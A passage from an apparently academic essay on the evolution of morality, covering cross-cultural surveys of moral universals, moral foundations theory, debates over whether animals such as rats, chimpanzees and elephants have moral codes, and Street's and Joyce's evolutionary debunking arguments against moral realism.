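Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the survey to 256 societies in *Moral universals* (2024). They compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven behaviours and used a program to count those words in ethnographic passages about morality. Most of the seven again appeared in most societies and in every region, with small differences between regions and between ways of making a living. The results agreed reasonably well with the earlier reading by hand. The method is much faster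 but cruder, because a count of words about theft or kinship is a poor guide to exactly what people permit. Both surveys are also limited by their source material. *Gods are watching and so what?* points out that databases built from ethnographies have systematic gaps and do not sample the world's cultures representatively.

Some critics doubt that cooperation covers the whole of morality. In comments published with the 2019 article, Bloom observes that people everywhere moralise about sex and the treatment of corpses. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban mention the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents exchanges that both sides might want. Curry and colleagues reply that many such rules will turn out to serve cooperation, as rules about corpses do when they protect others from infection. They may be right in some cases, but if supporters of a theory can find a cooperative purpose for any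 rule once they know of it, the rule's existence is weak evidence for the theory.

### How much moral judgement varies

Researchers can learn little from surveys of approval about how people apply their rules. In 2016, H. Clark Barrett and colleagues compared moral judgements in ten societies, eight of them small-scale communities of foragers, herders or farmers. They told people stories about someone who did harm, such as taking another person's belongings, either on purpose or by accident. People in every society took some account of intentions or excuses, but the extent varied widely. People in Los Angeles judged deliberate harm much more harshly than accidental harm, while people on the Fijian island of Yasawa judged the two nearly alike.

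The Yasawans can think about intentions, although their culture discourages speculation about what is in other people's minds. Rita McNamara and colleagues found in 2019 that Yasawans gave more weight to intent in their judgements when prompted to concentrate on a person's thoughts. The capacity to think about intentions seems to be shared, but whether people use it in moral judgement depends on the local code.

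Economic games show similar variation. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, proposers offered 26 per cent on average and responders hardly ever refused. Among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, the average offer was more than half. The Au and Gnau of New Guinea often refused even offers above half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts the receiver in the giver's debt. Offers tended to be higher in societies whose members traded more in markets or depended more on working together.

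In a later set of games, people in every society that Henrich's team tested would pay to punish a player who had been stingy with someone else, though far more often in some societies than in others. Heyes cautions that an experimenter is always watching these games. Ethnographers report that people in small-scale societies rarely accept a personal loss to punish anyone unless they or their relatives have suffered serious harm.

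In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) found that people tended to condemn an act less severely if it had happened long ago or far away, or if an important local person had said it was acceptable. This suggests that everyday moral judgement is more about maintaining local order than applying rules to everyone.

### Moral foundations theory

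The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and several colleagues developed moral foundations theory to explain this mixture of similarity and difference. According to the theory, people are born with a few sensitivities, or foundations, which each culture builds on and emphasises to a different degree. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Separate and unequal* lists six in the current version, which divides fairness into equal treatment and giving people what they have earned.

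Researchers usually measure the moral foundations with a questionnaire. In American samples, liberals tend to give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weight all the foundations more evenly. Two people can therefore disagree strongly about a policy even when both have moral concerns, because one is thinking about harm and the other about loyalty.

Curry and colleagues argue that moral foundations theory has no principle for deciding what counts as a foundation, and that its list omits reciprocity, bravery, property and duties to kin. They would also drop purity, since avoiding filth and disease has no obvious link to cooperation. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, by contrast, faults the cooperative theory for neglecting disgust. On this point moral foundations theory has the advantage, because it describes what people actually moralise.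 For example, a man who thinks a private sexual act is depraved may know that it harms nobody and breaks no agreement.

Other psychologists, including Kurt Gray, think that people who condemn such acts do perceive harm in them, perhaps to the soul or to society, so care is the only real foundation. The dispute is hard to settle with questionnaires, because they show which considerations people recognise as moral, not how many separate mechanisms lie behind them. The original questionnaire also worked less well outside Western countries, where answers did not group neatly into the five foundations. Even a perfect fit would not test whether the foundations are innate, since children could learn all five kinds of concern.

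### Why early and universal do not mean innate

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes makes the most systematic case against inferring innateness from this kind of evidence. She mainly criticizes a model that the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006, in which people inherit mental mechanisms that evolved specifically for norms. One mechanism notices and infers the local rules, and another stores them and motivates people to obey them and to punish those who don't. Sripada and Stich leave open whether any particular rule is inborn, so one can accept their whole theory and still think that children learn all seven of Curry's rules.

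Heyes argues that universality has another explanation. All human societies face similar problems, and people with the same general intelligence may have found similar solutions many times. For example, farmers in many parts of the world build fences, but nobody thinks they inherit an instinct to do so. Repeated discovery is easier to believe because the rules of different societies agree only in outline than it would be if they were exactly the same.

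The early appearance of a moral intuition is also weak evidence that it is inborn, unless the child had too little information to learn it. In linguistics, the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument holds that if children know something about grammar that they could not have learned from the speech around them, that knowledge must be inborn. Heyes finds that norm psychologists rarely make such an argument about morality, and that children seem to have plenty of information to learn from. Adults reveal their attitudes in their tone of voice and casual remarks. Western parents reading a picture book with a child talk more about fairness when they explain why members of the child's own group deserve help. Nearly all four-year-olds, wherever they live, have probably heard that they must not hit.

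She also has positive evidence for ordinary learning. Children aged four to 13 who heard that members of a group commonly listen to one kind of music disapproved of a member who listened to another, and some said it was not allowed. A mechanism dedicated to moral rules should distinguish what is right from what is common. When adults learn that other people share their opinion, brain areas that also respond to food and money become active. Even the babies' preference for helpers, where it appears, seems to use the same brain processes as approaching or avoiding a lifeless object.

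On her own account, people inherit general abilities such as learning from reward, which they share with many other animals. On top of these, children learn explicit ways of thinking about rules from the people around them, much as they learn to read. Reading is too recent to have evolved genetically, yet it becomes so fast and automatic that literate adults cannot look at a word without reading it. A moral intuition could likewise be learned and still feel immediate and beyond argument.

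Heyes's criticisms mostly show that the evidence fits both theories, and she does not claim to have proved this account. Some rules might also be easier than others to acquire through general learning. People may pick up a rule against hurting children more readily than a rule against wearing shorts, because a child's scream is already unpleasant to hear. Inherited reactions would then influence the content of moral codes without any rule being inherited, and the parental-care hypothesis makes such influences likely. Debunking arguments that credit natural selection with the content of moral beliefs would have to allow for how much of that content was learned.

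### A common code or a common list

In the University of Oxford's *Seven moral rules found all around the world*, Curry draws a bolder conclusion from his survey: "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." But the survey recorded only whether people approved of each kind of behaviour, not how strongly they approved or what they did when two kinds conflicted. Curry and colleagues themselves had the impression that societies ranked the values differently. Societies differed on whether family or the group came first. Some imposed an overwhelming duty to take revenge, while others put the peace of the group above it.

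A moral code has to deal with conflicts between values, because people use it to judge what someone did. Suppose a man kills his brother's killer. In one village the neighbours praise him for his loyalty, and in the next they drive him out for restarting a feud. Both villages value kin, reciprocity and the good of the group, and both would score the same in the survey. The evidence therefore supports only a list of concerns that people nearly everywhere recognise. Each society forms its own code by ranking these concerns, deciding whom they protect and adding others.

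Even people within a single tradition can disagree about the ranking. In a comment on Curry and colleagues' article, the philosopher David Wong notes that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, taught that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict.

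## What a creature needs in order to have a moral code

Xunzi's advice assumes that a son can feel loyal to his father and still ask whether he ought to act on that loyalty. Some philosophers think a creature must be able to ask such questions to have any morality. Others think it only needs to care about someone. Several other requirements fall between these two, and a rat, a chimpanzee or a baby may meet some but not others.

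### Caring, and sensing what is appropriate

The least demanding requirement is concern for others. Care ethics, which feminist philosophers developed in the 1980s, treats concern as the root of morality. Its model is a parent who feeds a hungry child out of concern, without first working out a duty to do so. Most care ethicists add that carers must reflect on their feelings, because unexamined care can become excessive or controlling.

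Wrage (2022), in *Caring animals and care ethics*, drops that addition. She argues that people mostly look after each other without reflecting, and that the one being cared for can correct mistakes directly, as a baby does by continuing to cry. On her account, many animal parents are moral because their feelings move them to meet another's needs and because they take responsibility for particular individuals.

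According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Beth Dixon replies that animals have compassion only in a thin, nonmoral sense, since moral compassion includes a judgement about whether the other deserves kindness. That seems too strict, because a nurse who comforts an injured burglar can be acting morally without asking whether he deserves it. The greater difficulty with crediting compassionate animals with a moral code is that concern for one individual doesn't supply a standard for how others should behave.

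The philosopher Kristin Andrews asks for more than concern but much less than reasoning. For what she calls naïve normativity, an animal must recognise other agents, tell members of its own group from outsiders, learn the group's traditions from others, and be sensitive to whether behaviour is appropriate given those traditions. She thinks there is good evidence that many animals do the first three. She describes the fourth as a matter of feeling, so an animal meets it if it tends to have negative feelings when another breaks with custom, or positive ones when another conforms, even if it has no rule in mind.

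The vervet monkeys that switched to the local colour of maize had learned a tradition, but their switching does not show that the residents would have minded a newcomer who kept eating the other colour. Even if the residents had reacted badly, they might only have been surprised. A man can be upset that his usual train is cancelled without thinking that anyone has behaved improperly.

### Judging from outside

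For De Waal, a creature must be able to judge acts that do not affect it. He writes that moral emotions are "disconnected from one's immediate situation" and deal with good and bad in a more abstract, disinterested way. He accepts that apes have sympathy and a basic sense of how others should treat *them*, but does not think this is enough.

A bystander's reaction can still have several explanations. Musschenga (2015), in *Moral Animals and Moral Responsibility*, describes three levels that Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues distinguish. A chimpanzee that harasses an infant's attacker may only be responding to the scream. It may instead see the attack as a violation and perhaps feel something like indignation, which would require some grasp of the infant's distress and its cause. Humans can also share their indignation, so that each person knows the others condemn the act too. Rudolf von Rohr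 and colleagues call only norms of this third kind moral, and conclude that only humans have a morality.

Musschenga doubts that shared indignation is the right test of a moral code. He imagines talking with some neighbours behind his house when a stranger climbs over his fence. He alone shouts, but the neighbours silently approve and would do the same if it were their fence. The norm against trespassing is therefore shared, although only the victim protests. This is a fair warning about de Waal's test, because bystanders who do nothing may still have a view. But human bystanders can tell us what they think, and we have no such way to distinguish silent approval from indifference in chimpanzees.

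A person can be biased about an act that doesn't affect her, for instance because the wrongdoer is her brother. David Hume and Adam Smith, eighteenth-century philosophers who based morality on feeling, therefore thought that moral judgement requires an impartial point of view. Hume thought that it begins when we share the pleasures and pains of people close to us, but becomes properly moral only when we set aside our own position and take up what he called the general point of view. Smith thought that we become impartial by imagining how an act looks from several people's positions and trying to feel what an impartial observer would feel. Hume believed that animals also share each other's feelings but have no sense of virtue or vice.

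According to Fitzpatrick, Philip Kitcher accepts that chimpanzees have real concern for each other but thinks it fails often, which would have made the societies of our ape-like ancestors fragile. An ape might help a companion in the morning and desert it in the afternoon for something better. Kitcher thinks early humans repaired such failures with "normative guidance", the ability to take in commands and apply them to one's own behaviour. On his account, this ability depends on language. It gives a creature a way to act well when it doesn't feel like it, but it doesn't guarantee impartiality, since the command might be to help only one's own clan.

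### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard sets the most demanding requirement, which she calls normative self-government. Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, describes it as the ability to do something because one thinks one ought to. She had used the idea in a 2006 reply to de Waal, and her argument there goes roughly like this:

1. An animal that acts on purpose acts on some ground. A rat sees a cat as something to flee, and so it runs.
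2. A person can also be aware of the ground itself. She knows that she is afraid and that her fear inclines her to run.
3. This awareness gives her some distance from the fear. She can ask whether being afraid really gives her a reason to run.
4. She can answer by judging what she ought to do, and that judgement can move her, even against her fear.
5. The essence of morality is the ability to form such judgements and act on them.
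6. Other animals do not have this ability, so they are not moral, however kindly they behave.

Korsgaard objects that most evolutionary accounts look for the content of morality, such as helping and sharing, and overlook the form of moral motivation. Suppose two sisters visit a sick aunt. One goes because she enjoys the aunt's company. The other would rather stay at home but goes because she thinks she ought to. They do the same thing, but only the reluctant sister has to govern herself. A man who kills his brother's killer because he thinks he ought to is also using this ability, though he uses it badly, so a creature can pass Korsgaard's test without being kind.

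She credits Darwin with at least trying to explain how the ability evolved, but finds his account unsatisfactory. Drawing on Nietzsche and Freud, she speculates that the ability began when the instincts behind dominance turned inward, so that a creature used to submitting to others came to give orders to itself.

The fifth step needs the most support. Fitzpatrick explains that it rests on Korsgaard's constructivist theory of obligation, which locates the source of moral claims in the agent's own will. On her view, a creature that cannot reflect cannot place itself under an obligation, and so it has no obligations. She therefore denies that sympathy is even a building block of morality. Sympathy may have come first in our history, but she holds that no amount of it can create an obligation.

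Someone could accept this theory of obligation and still reject her test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that she confuses what gives moral claims their authority with what it takes to have moral attitudes. A villager who has never questioned a rule may still condemn anyone who breaks one, including strangers who have done him no harm. He may have no good answer when asked why the rules bind him, but he shares standards with his neighbours and judges conduct by them, which is all that a moral code in the descriptive sense requires.

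### Rowlands on control and moral subjects

Mark Rowlands attacks the argument that morality requires reflection, which he attributes to both Kant's and Aristotle's followers. They argue that a creature cannot control its motives unless it can scrutinise them. If it cannot control them, it makes no sense to say that it should resist or embrace them, and so, they conclude, its motives are not moral ones.

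Rowlands denies that scrutiny explains control. Suppose a woman sees that her neighbour is inside a burning house. She is afraid to go in, but she notices the fear, judges it a poor reason to stay outside, and goes in. The judgement is another state of her mind, and Rowlands asks why she has any more control over it than over the fear. If she controls it by scrutinising it, she needs a second judgement about the first, and the same question arises about the second. The chain has to stop at some thought that she does not scrutinise. Either she can control that thought, in which case control does not require scrutiny, or she can't, in which case scrutiny never gave her control.

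A Kantian can reply that the woman doesn't just observe her judgement, as she observes her fear. She judges by making up her mind, and that is control. But on this view, control depends on how the judgement belongs to her, which thoughts about her thoughts don't explain. Rowlands's argument therefore succeeds against the claim that reflection by itself produces control, but it doesn't show that reflection makes no difference. Someone who notices that hunger is making her irritable can put off an argument until after lunch, an option that a creature unable to notice its moods doesn't have.

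Rowlands's positive case for moral animals begins with Myshkin, a figure based on the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. Myshkin feels compassion when others suffer, and it moves him to help them, but he cannot ask whether he should feel it. Rowlands thinks it would be odd to deny that Myshkin acts for moral reasons, but that we should not hold him responsible, since he cannot examine what moves him. He concludes that Myshkin is a moral subject, a being that sometimes acts for moral reasons, but not a moral agent, who can be held responsible for what he does. An animal that helps out of compassion could be a moral subject too.

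The example is persuasive partly because Myshkin is human. Readers may assume that he understands other people, although this is not part of the description. It is less clear what they should think about a rat.

### Whether distress can track what is bad

To extend the case to animals, Rowlands has to explain how an emotion can be moral when the creature that has it makes no moral judgement. He argues that emotions can "track" moral propositions. As Wrage explains it, an emotion tracks a proposition if the truth of the proposition would guarantee that the emotion is well founded. For example, if a companion's distress is bad, then being distressed by it is well founded. Nasty emotions can track propositions too. Delight in someone's misfortune tracks the proposition that the person's suffering is good, and one can feel the delight without having that thought.

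When a rat frees a soaked companion, some mechanism in the rat makes it distressed when its companion is and gives it an urge to help. If the mechanism does this reliably, and if distress is bad, then something bad about the companion's situation moves the rat to help. The rat doesn't need the concept "bad" for this, just as a person doesn't need to know about bacteria to reliably avoid spoiled milk.

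This account has the advantage of not requiring animals to think about their own thoughts, but it depends heavily on what the mechanism responds to. Rats did not free strangers of an unfamiliar strain until they had lived with a rat of that strain, though a stranger's distress is presumably just as bad. Rats also kept away from a companion that was struggling in a very tight cylinder. Both results suggest that a rat's distress may track something narrower than the badness of another's distress, such as trouble for a familiar companion, or something about the rat itself, such as an unpleasant noise it wants to stop. Human compassion is patchy too, so patchiness alone does not rule out tracking, but it does make a single rescue weak evidence for it.

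A deeper objection is that the rat can respond to the badness of distress only if distress really is bad. Fitzpatrick notes that Rowlands relies on a broadly consequentialist theory, in which the moral features of a situation are things like suffering and well-being, and arguably on moral realism too. An error theorist would say that there is no badness for the rat's distress to track, and could describe the rat, the mechanism and the rescue without mentioning anything moral.

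Rowlands probably needs less than full realism, because a constructivist also thinks that "this creature's distress is bad" can be true, and could accept that the rat responds to what makes it true. But Rowlands does need some moral claims to be true, which is an awkward requirement for a theory of animal psychology. If error theory is correct, then on his account neither the rat nor Myshkin nor anyone else has moral reasons. But people would still have moral codes in the descriptive sense, just as they can have a religion whether or not its god exists. Tracking may therefore be a way to judge whether an animal's motives deserve moral respect, which is one of Rowlands's main interests, but it is a poor test of whether the animal has a code.

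### Duane and Lola

The case of Duane, a chimpanzee who killed a female named Lola, makes it harder to separate moral motives from responsibility. According to the writer Carl Safina, as cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duane was a former top male who had begun leading females away from the group to keep them for himself. Lola seems to have misunderstood him, offering to mate on the spot when he wanted her to leave with him. After several failed attempts to lead her away, he attacked her. Safina attributes the attack to a murderous rage caused by frustration, since a male gains nothing by killing a fertile female.

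Rowlands can say that Duane had bad motives but nobody should blame him. He says something similar about two ten-year-old boys who murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in England in 1993. The boys admitted planning to kill a child, so their motives were evil, but they were too young to bear an adult's responsibility.

Several recent philosophers doubt that moral motives can be separated so neatly from responsibility. On one influential theory, we hold people responsible for the quality of their will, meaning the care, indifference or malice their acts express. If a friend does our shopping simply to make our day easier, she shows good will, and we are grateful even if she never thought about duty. If an elephant can show good will in the same way, gratitude seems fitting. If Duane showed complete indifference to whether Lola lived, resentment seems fitting too. On this theory, whatever makes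 a motive good or bad enough to be moral also makes the creature that acts on it open to praise or blame.

It isn't clear that Duane's rage expressed any attitude to Lola's welfare. A man who kicks a vending machine that has kept his money is not showing any meaningful indifference to its welfare. But chimpanzees notice each other's distress and can hold back their impulses, so the comparison with the machine may make Duane seem less blameworthy than he is.

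Musschenga offers a better reason for keeping responsibility separate. He observes that much human conduct is as automatic as an animal's, and asks why we still hold people responsible for it. A driver who speeds through a village every morning out of habit gives it no thought, but we blame her because she could decide to change. Musschenga thinks that animals can also interrupt their habits, but not deliberately. Duane might have held back if a stronger male had appeared. But if Musschenga is right, Duane could not have concluded that beating Lola was wrong and held back for that reason. This makes him different from a man who kills in a rage, even if their motives were equally bad.

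Judging that an animal did wrong does not commit anyone to punishing it, just as a person can think that a foreign government mistreats its citizens without having any standing to penalise it. Some people nevertheless reject animal responsibility because punishing an animal seems absurd, and medieval trials of pigs and other animals now look ridiculous. Marc Bekoff and Jessica Pierce suggest that only members of an animal's own community can properly hold it to account, so chimpanzees could blame Duane but people could not. Rowlands points out that this would make it hard to explain why people may praise the gorilla Binti Jua for protecting a human child.

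Duane's case therefore gives some support to the idea of a moral subject, if blame depends on what a creature could have done in response to reasons. Whether chimpanzees have a moral code depends less on Duane's own mind than on what the others did, because a community could treat his attack as a violation whether or not he was responsible in any philosophical sense.

### Elephants and ubuntu

The requirements so far concern what an individual can feel or think, but a code belongs to a group. *Ubuntu in Elephant Communities* (Wrage, Papadopoulos and Benz-Schwarzburg, 2023) starts from the group. It uses ubuntu, an African moral philosophy with a name from the Nguni Bantu languages, which holds that people become moral beings through their community. The philosopher John Mbiti summed it up as "I am, because we are; and since we are, therefore I am".

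In ubuntu, a person's duties come with her relationships. A child ought to listen and learn, and an elder ought to guide. People discover these duties by taking part in community life rather than deriving them from a principle. Elders matter because they have learned from experience how to keep relationships going, and they serve as examples of what others should become.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, members of a moral community cooperate in caring for each other and for the community, and respected elders lead without coercion. Wrage and colleagues argue that African elephants fit this description. Elephant families raise calves together under the leadership of older females, protect their members, mourn their dead and pass knowledge to the next generation.

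They also describe what happened when people destroyed such communities. Between 1992 and 1997, adolescent male elephants killed more than 40 white rhinos in South Africa's Pilanesberg National Park. The young males had survived culls in which they saw their families die, and had grown up without older bulls. When managers brought in older bulls, the killings stopped at once. This is good evidence that elephants need elders to behave normally, but ubuntu's elders are supposed to lead by example rather than through greater size.

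Some philosophers object to using ubuntu in this way. Kai Horsthemke argues that it is centred on humans, because it values animals for what they do for human communities and ranks them below people. Wrage and colleagues read ubuntu differently, taking the contributions of animals and ecosystems to show how widely a community depends on others. They also take up Filip Maj's question of why an animal's moral status should depend on whether *people* can form relationships with it, when animals form relationships with each other.

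That reply is partly convincing, since nothing in the idea of caring for one another and respecting elders restricts it to one species. But in ubuntu, someone who recognises that she is an elder also feels bound to guide others, and people can fall short of what their place in the community requires. A matriarch elephant who leads her family to water does what an elder should do, but elephants may practise what ubuntu values without having any idea of it as a value. To tell whether they have a standard, we would want to know how the family treats a matriarch who abandons a calf, and whether the abandonment matters to females that have no calf of their own.

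### Five cases compared

The table applies each requirement to five cases. "Shown" means there is good evidence for the capacity. "Disputed" means there is evidence, but also a serious rival explanation. "Absent" means only that good evidence is lacking, because nobody can prove that a rat, for example, never thinks impartially.

| | Concern for others | Sense of what is appropriate | Judging acts that do not affect oneself | Impartial point of view | Reflective self-government |
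|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuing rat | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Policing chimpanzee | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Absent | Absent |
| Elephant family | Disputed | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Human infant | Disputed | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Absent |
| Human adult | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |

A rat that frees a trapped companion may be relieving its own distress, and nobody has tested how rats treat one that leaves a companion trapped. A chimpanzee that breaks up a fight may care about peace in the group or about his own rank. Whether chimpanzees judge others is disputed, because they stared at films of infanticide but did not punish a thief that had robbed another chimpanzee.

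The impartial point of view that Hume and Smith described involves correcting a bias. A policing male takes neither side in a fight, but he may have no favourite and so no bias to correct. If he does have a favourite, stopping both fighters does not show that he has set that preference aside. Better evidence would be a male that regularly intervened against his own allies when they had started the fight.

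The infant's row shows that a creature need not meet the requirements in order of difficulty. Babies who prefer a helper to a hinderer may be judging an act that did not affect them, though the largest study found no such preference. Those experiments did not test whether babies have any sense of local custom, which is supposedly less demanding. In principle, a creature could judge strangers' acts before it had learned any traditions.

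Adults are rated "shown" on every requirement, but the evidence doesn't establish that they use these abilities regularly. People can take an impartial view, though they tend to condemn an act less severely if it happened far away. They can also change their behavior after thinking about what they ought to do, as some students did when they bought less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it.

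### Whom the strict tests leave out

If having a morality requires reflective self-government, then some humans lack it as well as animals. Andrews (2013), in *Ape Autonomy*, reads Korsgaard as requiring people to think about their own beliefs and desires as such. Children do not begin to understand what a belief is until they are about four, and they miss some implications of the concept for years after that. Yet parents treat much younger children as capable of behaving well or badly. Some adults with severe cognitive disabilities would not meet the requirement either. Psychological research suggests that even typical adults seldom consult their reasons when they make a moral judgement.

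Korsgaard has a good answer about typical adults, because her test is whether people can step back from their motives, even if they rarely do. Andrews objects that people would then fail to meet their moral obligations most of the time. But that follows only if morality requires constant reflection, and it might require reflection only when something has gone wrong.

This answer doesn't work for three-year-olds, who don't have the ability yet. Korsgaard could accept that they have no morality, since few people hold a three-year-old fully responsible anyway. This wouldn't leave small children unprotected, because a being can matter morally without having a morality. She thinks people have a strong obligation to treat other animals decently, even when they have to give something up to do so, precisely because people can ask what they ought to do.

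The objection is much stronger if the test is meant to identify who has moral attitudes. Young children protest when someone breaks a rule, and some four-year-olds punish an attacker on a victim's behalf even after seeing an adult do the opposite. It would be strange to say that morality has nothing to do with these children until they can examine their own motives. De Waal's test deals with them better because it depends on what they object to rather than how they think about themselves.

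If a child's protest at an injustice to someone else counts toward having a moral code without any evidence of reflection, the same protest from a chimpanzee should count too. Children plainly make such protests, but it is not yet clear whether chimpanzees do.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Fitzpatrick thinks that people in this debate often misunderstand each other because they are asking different questions. De Waal replied to Korsgaard that denying the animal roots of morality is like climbing a tower and then announcing that only the top floor deserves the name "tower". He said animals occupy several of its floors. Fitzpatrick thinks this reply misses Korsgaard's point. De Waal wants to know which capacities evolved into human morality and what they are for, and the capacities we share with other animals are clearly part of morality in that sense. Korsgaard is asking what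 makes something a moral claim on anyone, and on her view those shared capacities belong to something other than morality.

Among those who share de Waal's project, the disagreement has even less substance. Bekoff and Pierce count sympathy and simple norms as morality. The philosopher Richard Joyce reserves "moral judgement" for creatures that can think of a punishment as deserved, and Jesse Prinz for those disposed to feel emotions such as guilt, shame and contempt. They could all agree about which animals have which capacities and still disagree about which to call moral. Fitzpatrick compares this with asking whether the alarm calls of vervet monkeys are a language. They are in one sense and not in another, and no discovery about the monkeys would show which sense is correct. By contrast, experiments could settle physicists' disagreement about whether heat was a fluid or the motion of particles.

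He recommends that researchers drop the question of whether animals are "moral" or "proto-moral" and study each capacity separately. This is good advice, because choosing a definition would change which column of the table counts as the threshold but would not resolve any of the eight cells marked "disputed". Those disputes are about what rats, chimpanzees, elephants and babies are responding to.

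Some people resist this advice because the word seems to matter a good deal. The philosopher Tibor Machan, for example, argues that humans matter more than other animals because human life involves "moral tasks". Fitzpatrick answers that such an argument has to name the capacity it relies on, show which species have it and explain why it should give anyone greater importance, which the label alone doesn't do.

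The dispute between Korsgaard and Rowlands depends on what moral value is, so it is not just about words. Korsgaard traces moral value to the will of a creature that can reflect, while Rowlands finds it in features of a situation, such as suffering. Fitzpatrick thinks there is "something fishy" about defining moral thinking to fit one's favourite theory of value. Joyce and Kitcher instead start with how moral thinking evolved and then ask what that implies about moral truth.

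## The argument that evolution undermines belief in moral truth

Darwin wrote that people raised like hive-bees would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. His remark shows why the evolution of moral thinking might be a problem for moral truth. He was warning readers not to expect every clever social animal to end up with human morals. He compared the moral sense to the sense of beauty, which different animals may have even though they admire very different things. A bee with a human intellect would also have a conscience, but it would be based on a bee's instincts. Darwin thought bees had acquired the urge to kill close relatives because it served the community.

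Darwin did not conclude that there are no moral truths, but it is easy to see why someone might. The bees would be as sure of their duty to kill their brothers as people are that killing a brother is wrong. A biologist could explain both convictions in the same way, by describing how each helped the ancestors of those who hold it, without saying which is true. If people hold theirs only because their ancestors lived like apes rather than bees, it is unclear what reason they have to think that the apes' way of life led to the true belief.

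Philosophers have developed this worry into at least two arguments. Sharon Street uses it to argue against moral realism, and Richard Joyce uses it to argue that moral beliefs are unjustified.

### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, addresses realism about values of every kind, including what is good and what people have reason to do. The realists she has in mind hold that truths about value don't depend even on the attitudes people would have after careful reflection. Her argument goes roughly like this:

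1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
2. According to realists, there are truths about value that do not depend on anyone's attitudes.
3. Realists must say either that selection's influence had no relation to those truths or that it had some relation.
4. If it had no relation, our being mostly right would be an extraordinary coincidence, so most of our value judgements are probably mistaken.
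5. If it had some relation, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths. That is a scientific claim, and a rival explanation of the same judgements is better.
6. Realists are therefore left with either sweeping scepticism or bad science, which is a reason to reject realism.

To support the first premise, Street lists judgements that people in most times and places accept, such as that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that a kindness deserves a kindness in return. She then reverses each judgement. A creature that saw kinship as a reason to attack would leave few descendants, and no society makes that a central value.

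Street thinks that people inherit a tendency to experience certain responses as called for, as a bird may feel drawn to feed its chicks, rather than finished judgements, which require language. If those tendencies had been different, people's judgements would have differed too, in loosely corresponding ways. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mother is soon ready to mate with the killer. If humans had evolved like lions, they might regard such killings as appropriate. Street makes her argument conditional on this evolutionary picture being roughly right, which some philosophers and psychologists dispute.

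Street illustrates the problem with denying any relation between evolutionary pressures and moral truth by imagining someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck, because the wind and tides have nothing to do with where the sailor wants to go. One objection is that people can reflect on their values and sometimes reject what their instincts suggest. Street replies that reflection always tests some value judgements against others. If selection distorted nearly all of them, then the judgements people use to test the rest are mostly distorted too.

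Consistency is not itself a product of parental or tribal feeling, but it does not defeat her reply as long as realists accept that selection had nothing to do with moral truth. A woman who cares about her own child's pain but dismisses a stranger's can notice that the two pains are alike and that she ought to treat them alike. She could do that by ceasing to care about both. To extend her concern to the stranger, she has to trust her judgement that her child's pain matters, and Street says selection gave her that kind of judgement.

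### Tracking and the adaptive link

Most realists would prefer to say that selection helped people find the truth. Derek Parfit suggested that our ancestors were selected for their ability to respond to reasons, much as giraffes were selected for their long necks. Street calls this the tracking account. She defends a rival, the adaptive link account, on which a value judgement works like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Both connect a situation with a response that tended to increase reproductive success, and the judgement would have been just as useful if it had been false.

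The difference is clearest in her example of caring for one's offspring. On both accounts, ancestors who thought they should look after their young left more descendants. On the tracking account, this was because parents really should look after their young, and grasping that truth was an advantage. On the adaptive link account, ancestors who thought they should look after their young tended to do so, and more of the young survived. The truth of the judgement adds nothing to this explanation. A bird's urge to feed its chicks likewise keeps them alive whether or not the bird has a duty to feed them.

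Street argues that the adaptive link account is the better explanation on three counts. The first is that it makes fewer assumptions, because it doesn't need independent truths about value. The second is that it is clearer. An animal that fails to notice a fire gets burned, but it is hard to say what would happen to a parent who fed her children without grasping any truth about her duty to feed them. Not every truth is useful for an animal to detect. Most organisms, for example, do fine without sensing very low-frequency radio waves.

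Finally, she thinks the adaptive link account explains more. People everywhere tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which makes sense if this tendency directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. Few realists would want to say that people have this tendency because outsiders really do deserve less. The account also explains why people lack some conceivable values, such as the belief that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Our ancestors would have gained nothing from believing this.

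Of these points, the bias against outsiders is the hardest to reconcile with the tracking account. A realist can say that selection tracked moral truth imperfectly, just as generally good eyesight is subject to illusions. But scientists can explain visual illusions by how the eye and brain process light, and can check what people see with a ruler. The realist needs a comparable explanation of why selection led people to the truth about children but not about strangers, and saying that favouring one's group was useful just repeats the adaptive link account. Artiga (2015), however, argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the main objections to tracking are flawed and that realists can therefore resist the dilemma.

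Street also claims that realists have no third option, because any relation other than tracking would leave selection pushing people away from the truth or in some unrelated direction. Many realists reject this and look for an indirect connection between selection and the truth. Anti-realists can explain the connection more easily, since they can say that truths about value depend on attitudes that selection helped to shape.

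### Joyce and the Napoleon pill

Joyce's argument begins with a similar history but concentrates on the idea of duty itself rather than particular duties. He thinks selection first favoured helping relatives and then reciprocal help between non-relatives. A desire to help would not have reliably produced this behaviour alone, because people get tired or distracted and have other desires. A belief that one *has to* help, whatever one wants, is more dependable. On his account, people therefore evolved a disposition to believe in moral obligations, although this disposition needs the right environment to develop.

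*The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a set of Harvard lecture notes, reconstructs the rest as follows:

1. We evolved to make moral judgements because making them improved our ancestors' reproductive success.
2. Making them would have improved it even if they had not been true.
3. So we would have evolved to make them even if they had not been true.
4. So we evolved to make them irrespective of their truth.
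5. So our moral judgements are unjustified.

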